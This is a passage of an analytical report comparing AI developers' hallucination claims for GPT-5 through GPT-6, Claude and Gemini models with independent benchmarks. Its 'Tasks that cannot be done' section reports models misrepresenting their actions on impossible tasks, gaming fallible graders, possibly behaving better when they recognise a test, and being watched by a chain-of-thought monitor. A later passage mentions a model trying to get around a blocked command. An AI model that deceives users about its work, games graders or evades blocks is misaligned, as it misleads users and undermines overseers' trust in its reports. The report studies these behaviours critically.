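OpenAI's publicity slightly overstated these results. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says that the reasoning model's responses are about 80% less likely than o3's "to contain a factual error". The system card's figure covers only "major" errors, which the card does not define, and OpenAI does not report how many responses contained any error. If wrong claims occurred independently, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses would contain at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because Islam and colleagues found that errors cluster within answers,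 but it is at least 4.8%, the share of responses with a major error.

### How far to trust the grader

OpenAI does not name the model that graded the ChatGPT conversations. To check this grader, OpenAI had human reviewers independently judge claims it had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the reviewers did.

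That may be right, since checking many small claims is tedious for people. But OpenAI was judging a dispute about its own grader and published none of the disputed claims.

The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the table, where the grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong. Suppose the reviewers had checked a random sample of a model's claims and disagreed with the grader on 25%. At most 12.9 of those 25 points could be claims that only the grader marked as wrong, so at least 12.1 points would be claims that only the reviewers marked as wrong. The grader could then have found more errors than the reviewers only if they had judged nearly every claim it marked as wrong to be correct.

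More likely, the sample contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had marked wrong. If so, the 75% is mainly evidence about the errors the grader marks, and weak evidence about the errors it misses. OpenAI does not describe the sample.

A comparison between GPT-5 and o3 can be fair even if the grader makes mistakes. If the grader misses half of each model's errors, the percentage reduction stays the same. If it wrongly rejects the same share of both models' true claims, the real reduction is larger than the reported one. But the reported reduction would be too large if GPT-5's remaining errors were more plausible than o3's and so harder to find. OpenAI warned in *Introducing GPT-5.2*, its announcement of a later model, that the models it uses to detect errors "may make errors themselves".

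Outsiders cannot repeat this test because the prompts come from private conversations. The system card also omits the responses, the instructions for this grader, the number of prompts and any margin of error.

### Long answers to public prompts

OpenAI's second test is easier to repeat because it uses public prompts from LongFact and FActScore, and OpenAI published the grader's instructions. A language model wrote LongFact's questions, which ask for detailed answers about broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places. FActScore asks for biographies of notable people.

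OpenAI used o3 as the grader. One run of o3 listed the distinct factual claims in each response that were relevant to the prompt. A separate run then received the claims in groups of ten, along with the full response, and searched the web up to three times per claim. It marked each claim as true, false or unsure. The table combines two OpenAI charts and shows the share of claims that were wrong.

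| Model | Web search | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-main | Off | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

The rows without search are based on the assumption that the bars in OpenAI's chart follow the order of its legend. For the reasoning models, that order is consistent with OpenAI's table for developers, which covers the same tests. The table omits GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, but swapping their rows would not change the conclusions below.

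OpenAI's claim that gpt-5-thinking makes more than five times fewer factual errors than o3 holds in all six comparisons. Without search, GPT-4o's error rate was slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking's on both parts of LongFact but about 50% higher on FActScore.

Much of the improvement in this test therefore reversed an increase that came with o3. On FActScore, o3's error rate was 18.6 percentage points above GPT-4o's, and gpt-5-thinking's was 20.5 points below o3's, so about nine tenths of the reduction only brought the rate back to GPT-4o's level. The developer table supports this reading with a second model that does not reason, GPT-4.1, which had error rates of 0.7%, 1.1% and 6.7%, compared with 1.0%, 1.2% and 2.8% for GPT-5.

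Undoing the increase was still useful because GPT-5 kept the benefits of reasoning. It answered 85.7% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA correctly, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4.1. But a user who moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-thinking and worked without search would have seen a much smaller change in hallucination in long answers than the comparison with o3 suggests.

A gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points between GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking on LongFact is too small to rank them. OpenAI published two FActScore error rates for GPT-5 on the same day that differ by more than that, 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking in the chart and 2.8% for GPT-5 in the developer table. The developer table used high reasoning effort, and the difference may come from that setting or from chance.

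The error rates themselves also call for caution. OpenAI does not report how many claims each model made on these prompts, so a model could have lowered its rate by writing less about people it knew little about. OpenAI also does not explain how it counted claims that o3 marked as unsure. If only claims marked false count as errors, an invented detail about an obscure person would not raise the rate when no web page mentions that detail. VeriScore would count it against the model. This difference may be one reason OpenAI's error rates are so far below the share of unsupported claims that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1, although the models and prompts also differed.

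When search was off, OpenAI told o3 to ignore statements such as "no reliable information is available" on a topic, even if they were false. Otherwise, o3 could have counted an error against a model that recalled nothing about the topic, because the statement is a claim about the web. The rule also means that a model gets no error for using such a statement as a false excuse.

In this test, o3 graded both its own answers and GPT-5's, which may have biased the comparison against GPT-5. If o3 was lenient towards claims it would have made itself, its measured error rate was too low and the reported gain was too small.

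### Short questions without search

On SimpleQA, OpenAI reports only a "slight improvement" over o3. The abstention column is what remains of 100%.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |

gpt-5-thinking's error rate was six points lower than o3's, mostly because it abstained more often. It answered only one more question in a hundred correctly. Of the questions it attempted, it got 42% wrong, compared with 46% for o3. The smaller GPT-5 mini reduced errors much further by abstaining on about half of the questions.

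The card's SimpleQA figures are shares of all questions, as the split that Kalai and colleagues gave for the mini models confirms. The figures are easy to misread because the card and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* both state that SimpleQA measures accuracy "for attempted answers".

The SimpleQA error rate that OpenAI reported for o3, the baseline for gpt-5-thinking, fell from 51% in April 2025 to 46% four months later. OpenAI notes that its comparisons use the latest versions of its live models, so results may differ slightly from those at launch, but this five-point drop is almost as large as the six-point gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking in the later results.

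The SimpleQA results also suggest that GPT-5 did more than fix what had gone wrong in o3. On these questions, o3 made fewer errors than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking made fewer still. The large increase in errors from GPT-4o to o3 appeared only in long answers written from memory.

The difference may arise partly because a model writing a biography or an explanation can leave out details it is unlikely to get right. Each SimpleQA question requires one particular detail, so the model can only answer or abstain. A model that learned to be more selective about its claims would improve greatly on LongFact and FActScore but only slightly on SimpleQA, as gpt-5-thinking did. OpenAI has not confirmed that it trained for this, and the missing claim counts make the explanation hard to test.

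### Tasks that cannot be done

OpenAI separately reports deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Some deceptive responses are also hallucinations, such as a confident description of an image that does not exist. OpenAI blames part of the problem on reinforcement learning, in which a model can earn a high reward for a confident answer that convinces a fallible grader, even when its chain of thought expresses doubt.

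OpenAI measured deception with three tests of its own and AbstentionBench, Meta's set of unanswerable questions. For the missing-image test, it took questions from CharXiv, a chart-reading benchmark, and removed all the charts.

| Test | Measure | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | Deceptive responses | 17% | 47% |
| Broken browsing tools | Deceptive responses | 11% | 61% |
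| Missing images | Deceptive responses | 9% | 87% |
| AbstentionBench | Recall (higher is better) | 0.53 | 0.44 |

In the coding test, gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The improvements are very large, but the first three tests closely resemble the settings in which OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting failure. OpenAI does not state in the card whether the test tasks differed from the training tasks, so the model may have learned to recognise these particular situations.

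On AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of situations, the gain was nine points, and gpt-5-thinking still answered almost half of the questions it should have abstained on. The model's honesty about broken tools seems to have carried over only partly to other kinds of unanswerable questions.

OpenAI also reported recall on this benchmark but not precision, the share of a model's abstentions that are justified. Kirichenko and colleagues included answerable questions so that they could measure precision, but they concentrated on recall because the models they tested seldom abstained without good reason. That may not hold for a model that was rewarded for admitting it couldn't solve a problem, and higher recall could mean that it abstains more often on every kind of question.

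The missing-image result turned out to depend on the wording of the prompts. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 had at first been more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict formats, such as "Only output an integer", which a model cannot obey while also explaining that the image is missing. Software that calls a model often imposes such formats, so good behaviour in open conversation may not carry over.

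A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. At OpenAI's request, the outside organisation Apollo Research ran tests designed to provoke deception and found it in about 4% of gpt-5-thinking's runs and 8% of o3's. It also found that gpt-5-thinking often reasoned about what a typical evaluation looks like or what the grader wants, but did so less often in runs where it acted deceptively. This is only a correlation, but a question about a missing chart is easy to recognise as a test, so the 9% could be lower than the rate in ordinary use.

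OpenAI's check on ChatGPT use partly addresses this worry. OpenAI ran a monitoring model over the chains of thought from a large, representative set of real ChatGPT conversations. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking. The rate fell by more than half, but this was a much smaller reduction than those on missing images and broken tools. gpt-5-thinking did worse in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them, though OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

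On an internal set of labelled conversations, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive responses, and 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive. If deception was more common in that set than in real traffic, more than 19% of flagged responses in real use would be false alarms. The monitor also works only when the chain of thought reveals that the model is misleading the user, so, like a confession, it cannot expose a wrong fact that the model has learned and treats as true.

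## What have developers claimed for later models, and can the claims be compared?

OpenAI published error rates for both GPT-5 and o3, so readers could calculate the reduction themselves. For most later models, the text of its reports gives only the percentage by which errors fell, and the comparison model, prompts and measure keep changing. Anthropic instead reports how many short questions its models answer correctly, answer wrongly and decline to answer. These figures help compare a model with its predecessor, but they cannot be combined into one trend.

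### The claims in one table

OpenAI's Instant models are fast models for everyday chat. In the GPT-6 family, Astra is the most capable model, Sol is a cheaper alternative, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. GPT-5.6 also had Sol and Luna models.

Four rows of the table come from OpenAI's own *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The others come from less reliable secondhand accounts: the news site Aigazine for GPT-5.2, FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) for the October version of GPT-6 Luna, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column shows whether the text gives actual rates or only a change.

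| Model | Compared with | Prompts | Search | Reported result | Rates in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Modelled on real ChatGPT conversations | Unclear | Wrong claims 1.5% → 0.8%; responses with a major error 8.8% → 5.8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Conversations in which users had flagged errors | Unclear | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; responses contain an error 3% less often | No |
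| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes; user-flagged | Unclear | 52.5% fewer false claims; 37.3% fewer | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy; user-flagged; high-stakes | Unclear | Error rates about 60% lower on all three | No |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | The same three sets | Unclear | Over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts, about 30% on the others | No |
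| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Unclear | "Substantially fewer" errors | No |
| GPT-6 Luna (29 October) | GPT-6 Luna (7 October) | Unclear | Unclear | More errors on all six measures | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hard short questions | Off | 60.1% correct, 12.9% unsure; Opus 4.6 41% correct | Yes |

An "Unclear" entry in the search column matters because search can greatly change error rates. In the GPT-5.6 test, for example, OpenAI gave the grading model web access but did not say whether the tested models also had it.

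A percentage reduction also doesn't show how common errors were. A 60% reduction could mean that the share of responses with an error fell from 40% to 16%, or from 5% to 2%. That is 24 fewer faulty responses per hundred in the first case and three fewer in the second. OpenAI charts the underlying rates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, but warns that they don't estimate how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use, because it chose prompts on which models are likely to hallucinate.

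Developers still advertise accuracy without an error rate, as Google did for Gemini 3. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of developers' own figures, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Readers cannot tell from this score whether the model declined the other questions or got them wrong. Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that benchmarks rank Gemini 4 Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate.

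### Why the reductions cannot be multiplied

In user-flagged conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. If these figures can be combined, the remaining error is 0.627 × 0.40 = 0.25 of the original, a reduction of about 75% over two releases.

That result is right only if both tests used the same prompts, the same grader and the same version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026, and did not specify in its August report which version it used in the hallucination test. The set of user-flagged conversations may also have changed between the tests.

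Two sets of figures for GPT-5 Thinking show how much a change of test can matter. The first row below comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025. The other two rows are figures that Aigazine took from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card of December 2025.

| Model and card | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
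| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In four months, GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims fell by three quarters, while its share of responses with a major error rose by half. Because a model update would probably move both shares in the same direction, the difference suggests that OpenAI changed the prompts, how it split answers into claims, or what it counted as a major error.

Comparing the two cards directly therefore gives strange results. On responses with a major error, GPT-5.2 looks worse than GPT-5 did at launch (5.8% against 4.8%), although it did better when OpenAI tested them together. On wrong claims, the rate appears to fall 94%, from 12.7% for o3 in the first card to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 in the second. Adjusting with GPT-5, which appears in both cards, gives a smaller reduction. GPT-5.2's rate was 0.8/1.1 of GPT-5's in the second card, and applying that ratio to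 GPT-5's 4.5% in the first gives 3.3%, which is 74% below o3's rate. This method is better, but it still assumes that GPT-5.2's advantage over GPT-5 would be the same on the earlier test.

Comparing two models through a third also fails if the third model's name covers two versions. In August, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in some products. It reported a score of 54.0 for the August version on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, but the GPT-6 Astra card lists 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card probably used the July version or let the model reason for longer. So the version that beat GPT-5.5 Instant by 60% may not be the one that Astra beat. The size of Astra's improvement also depends on the reasoning setting, and OpenAI says the gains were largest at very low settings.

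Even within one test, an improvement can look much larger when measured per claim than per response. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. Taken literally, the first figure is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 81% × 1.23 is about 100%. OpenAI may instead have meant that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. In that case, if errors occur independently, GPT-5.5 must have made about a quarter more claims per response to leave the share of responses with an error almost unchanged. Users would then have received more correct information, but only about 4% fewer false claims per response (0.77 × 1.25 = 0.96).

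OpenAI has avoided the problem elsewhere by rerunning older models on each new version of a test. When it revised five of its alignment tests in September 2026, including one that measures whether a model admits that its search tool is unavailable, it scored Astra again alongside the newer models. The revisions were slight, but GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rate of trying to get around a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%.

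### Prompts on which earlier models failed

User-flagged conversations are a reasonable place to look for errors that bother people, but testing on them can make a new model look better even if it is no more accurate overall. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, expects any new model to have a small advantage because the test consists of cases where existing models failed.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an old and a new model each always get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong because they lack the facts. Both have an error rate of 10%, but only 40 of the questions they miss are the same, because their training differed. If the developer tests both models on the 100 questions the old model missed, the old model gets all of them wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, which looks like a 60% reduction in errors.

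Rerunning the old model would not help, because it still lacks the facts. If the developer then builds a test from the new model's errors, and a third model repeats the same share of those errors, that release also shows a 60% reduction. Combining the two reductions gives 84%, even though all three models are equally accurate.

The real effect of selection is probably smaller. OpenAI's flagged conversations come from its "prior models", and if most predate the model used for comparison, that model benefits from the selection too. OpenAI does not break the conversations down by model. The GPT-5.6 results also provide a partial check, since one of the three sets represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and does not depend on flagged errors. Sol's error rate fell by about 60% on that set as well, so selection is unlikely to explain most of its gain.

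OpenAI reports no such check for GPT-6 Astra, only results on flagged conversations. These results measure whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. The second measure favours new models even more, because a response that makes a different error still does well on it.

### What Anthropic's three figures allow

Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview on three tests without search or other tools and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and uncertain. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience came from outside the company, while 100Q-Hard is an internal set of difficult questions written by people. Anthropic's main measure is net score.

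According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model answered 60.1% of 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. These two numbers are enough to calculate all the measures below.

| What a reader may want to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 100 − 60.1 − 12.9 | 27.0% |
| Net score | 60.1 − 27.0 | 33.1 |
| Wrong answers per attempt | 27.0 ÷ 87.1 | 31.0% |
| Wrong answers as a share of everything not answered correctly | 27.0 ÷ 39.9 | 67.7% |
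| Error penalty at which always abstaining would score as well | 60.1 ÷ 27.0 | 2.2 |

The model was wrong on almost a third of the questions it answered, and it gave wrong answers about twice as often as it said it was unsure. With a penalty of 3 points per error, it would have scored below zero. Reporting only its 27% hallucination rate would leave out these results.

The guide's text gives only one figure for the older Claude Opus 4.6, 41% correct. It describes Mythos Preview's score as nearly double that, although it is only 47% higher. Without the other figures, a reader can't tell how many of the remaining 59% of questions Opus 4.6 answered wrongly and how many it declined. If it declined more than 32% of all the questions, it made fewer errors than Mythos Preview, despite answering fewer correctly.

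Three figures per test are easy to produce for short questions. A long answer has no fixed number of possible claims, so a developer would have to report the average number of correct and wrong claims per response. OpenAI came close for GPT-5, when it published the number of correct claims per response and the share of claims that were wrong. It gives no number in the text of its GPT-5.5 card, stating only that the model makes more claims. Anthropic's format is also limited, because results on short questions do not reliably carry over to long answers. Outsiders also cannot repeat the 100Q-Hard test, because it is internal.

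### Results that got worse or disappeared

Newer models have not always made fewer errors. According to Aigazine, 1.5% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 8.8% of its responses contained a major error, compared with 7.3%. GPT-5.2's share of wrong claims was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, so part of its improvement over GPT-5.1 came from reversing the earlier increase.

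GPT-5.5 made fewer errors than GPT-5.4 on flagged conversations, but it appeared to fabricate facts more often in another test. For that test, OpenAI had it write new replies in conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use and checked them for several kinds of deception, including "fabricated facts". OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other, and promised to investigate. If it is right, the result means little, but it is the card's only evidence about invented facts in typical conversations.

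The clearest decline in accuracy came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but lower rates than GPT-5.6 Luna. Its answers to health questions were about 12% shorter, which by itself should have reduced the share containing an error. The update went to free and Go users and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after reaching their GPT-6 message limit.

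OpenAI has also narrowed what it reports. The GPT-5 card gave results for representative ChatGPT conversations, LongFact, FActScore and SimpleQA. The hallucination sections of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cards cover only user-flagged conversations, as do those in OpenAI's October publications *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The August card for GPT-5.6 is an exception, with three sets, but all are private, so outsiders cannot rerun them as they can LongFact or SimpleQA.

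In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2. The headings of its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cover professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and price, but not factual accuracy. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the ChatGPT version, released a week later, hallucinates considerably less.

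## Do independent tests confirm the reductions?

Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's tests on private ChatGPT conversations, so several groups have tested the models on their own questions. They mostly agree with the developers that newer reasoning models make fewer false statements, but they usually find smaller percentage reductions than the developers report. When answering hard questions without search, even the better models get a large share of their claims wrong.

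### HalluHard's three-turn conversations

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) created *HalluHard* because, they say, existing tests had become too easy to separate the best models. The researchers work at EPFL in Switzerland and at the ELLIS Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. Their test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question ends with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

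The grader is a pipeline built on GPT-5 mini. It extracts claims that cite a source, searches the web, opens the source (including PDF files) and checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim fails if either check fails. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it says that reference answers should not change over time, so the claim failed. The checker published with LongFact uses only search engine snippets, so it can miss an error like this.

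Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. The grader agreed with them on 97.0% of the decisions about whether a source existed and 87.9% of those about whether the source supported the claim. The LongFact checker agreed with them on 81.8% of the support decisions, and the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. The sample came from only ten answers, all about research papers, so the grader's accuracy in the other fields is less certain.

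Code rarely comes with citations, so for coding the grader reads the whole answer and fails it if it contains an invented package, import or function. The published average is the mean of all four fields, so it mixes shares of claims with shares of answers. The table separates the two, and its middle column is calculated from only the three fields with citations.

| Model | Published average | Failed claims, three cited fields | Failed coding answers |
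|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 71.8% | 78.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 64.8% | 72.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 58.8% | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 38.2% | 45.7% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 71.5% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 30.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 72.0% | 31.7% |
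| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 75.8% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76.8% | 77.5% | 74.6% |

Both changes that OpenAI presents as improvements, from GPT-5 to its reasoning version and then to GPT-5.2, also lower the rate here. But DeepSeek's model did no better overall with reasoning. In Python, reasoning raised the share of failed answers from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5 and from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2, although the share fell in the three less common languages.

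Web search helped more than reasoning did, but GPT-5.2 with search still failed on almost half of its cited claims. Models have more trouble describing a source correctly than finding a real one.

### Errors that return in later turns

In the three fields with citations, models failed more often in their second and third answers than in their first. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot taking the whole conversation as input for each answer, including its own earlier mistakes, which it then treats as established facts.

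To test this, they counted the incorrect references in first answers that came back later in the same conversation, using the research questions.

| Model | Incorrect references in first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
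| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |

The newer OpenAI models gave fewer incorrect references at first but repeated a larger share of them. GPT-5.2 without reasoning started with little more than half as many incorrect references as GPT-5 but repeated twice as many. A user who asks it to expand on an invented source is therefore more likely to get the same source again, which may look like confirmation.

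Repeated references probably explain only part of the rise, because most incorrect references did not reappear. An early mistake can also lead the user to ask for details of something that does not exist. Follow-up questions may be harder, too, because they are more specific. The coding results suggest that the questions matter, since coding failures became less common in later turns. Fan and colleagues found that coding conversations start broadly ("build X") and then narrow to a single function or bug, which leaves the model less room to make things up.

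### What GPT-5.5's 86% means

AA-Omniscience, the test from Artificial Analysis, consists of short factual questions that models answer without search. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources, then kept those that were difficult for leading models. Each model is instructed to give only the answer, and to say so clearly if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A Gemini model grades the replies as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that is right but less precise than the reference answer, such as "25" for 24.8, counts as partially correct.

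In April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. These percentages add up to 143%, so they must be shares of different sets of questions, and the model did not get 86% of all the questions wrong.

*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* correctly explained that the 86% is a share only of the questions GPT-5.5 did not get fully right. Those were 43% of the total, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The net score of 20 on the leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues confirms this, since it equals the 57% answered correctly minus the 37% answered wrongly. The remaining 6% were partial answers or abstentions, so the model declined at most 6% of the questions.

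GPT-5.5 gives about 0.65 false answers for every correct one (37 divided by 57). The website Live in the Future reported a ratio of about 1.51 because it divided 86 by 57. It also calculated that GPT-5.5's ratio is nearly 2.4 times that of Claude Opus 4.7, when it is about 1.5 times.

Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score can each be calculated from the other two. If the net score is N and the hallucination rate, written as a fraction, is h, then accuracy as a percentage is (N + 100h)/(1 + h). For Claude Opus 4.7, with a net score of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36%, that is 62/1.36, or about 46%. The table uses published figures where possible and calculated ones elsewhere. Because of rounding, some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.

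| Model | Date of results | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
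| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The hallucination rate rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5, while the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to 37%. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, but when it did not have the correct answer, it was less likely than GPT-5 to decline to answer.

A very low hallucination rate can also be misleading. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed in June 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny open model that probably knew few of the answers and declined to answer nearly all the other questions.

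### The latest leaderboard

The best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 33 in April 2026 and 54 in November 2026. The increase from April to November probably understates the progress, because version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original.

Google and Anthropic seem to have improved in different ways. Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro did in April, but only a few more correct ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered many more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.7, but its share of wrong answers was about the same. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but it was wrong on about 24% of the questions it answered, compared with about 7% for Carbon.

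These results partly support the claim Martindale reported, that benchmarks rank Gemini 4 Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon has the best net score, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate (4% against Carbon's 11%). No OpenAI model is in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate, but a comparison with rivals doesn't show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

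The test has some biases. Its questions are all in English and rely heavily on American and British sources, and questions written by GPT-5 may be easier for models in the GPT-5 family to follow. Developers could also train on the 10% of the original questions that Artificial Analysis published. There is little sign of that, since 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

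### Reruns of OpenAI's public tests

Haas and colleagues at Google checked OpenAI's SimpleQA results using their own cleaned version of the test. For both o3 and GPT-5 mini, the shares of correct and wrong answers they found were within five percentage points of those OpenAI reported. Google competes with OpenAI and used a different selection of questions, so the close match is good evidence that OpenAI reported its SimpleQA results fairly.

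The much larger reductions OpenAI reported for long answers have less outside support, although the prompts and grading instructions are public. Fan and colleagues took OpenAI's reported error rate of around 1% on LongFact as a sign that the test had become too easy. They built a harder test but did not run o3 on it, so their results cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 makes less than a fifth as many errors as o3.

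The company Vectara's well-known hallucination leaderboard tests whether a model stays faithful to a text it is given, as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains. A model that summarises documents faithfully may still invent facts, such as a person's birthday, when it has no text to work from. Vectara also had to replace the leaderboard's original documents after the leading models' scores bunched together at the top.

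Google has also built a benchmark of factual accuracy, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Google's own model, Gemini, came first on it. The benchmark's results are independent evidence about OpenAI's models but not about Gemini.

### Small tests with human checkers

Automatic graders make mistakes, and a person who already knows the facts can avoid many of them. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked roughly 30 models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked every answer against his own life. He is not a widely known researcher, so the test is more like asking about ordinary professionals than about celebrities.

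GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 made no errors, while o4-mini made seven. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that the GPT-5 models are more reliable than the earlier small reasoning models. But GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, both older, also made no errors, and GPT-5.1 made two. The sample is very small, with one answer per model about one person. Monperrus also didn't adjust the error counts for length, although the longest answer was eight times as long as the shortest, which GPT-5 nano wrote without errors. GPT-5 also referred the reader to other sources for up-to-date details, which Monperrus considers good practice.

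Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) reports on a larger test. Fact checkers and data scientists at the UK charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and fairness on civic questions.

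Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented old policies or figures as current, and gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied in all four nations. These faults differ from the invented sources in HalluHard. Bang and colleagues would not count answers that are only outdated as hallucinations, but such answers can still mislead someone about a benefit or a right to vote. Chatbots also gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question every day, which a test that asks each question once would miss.

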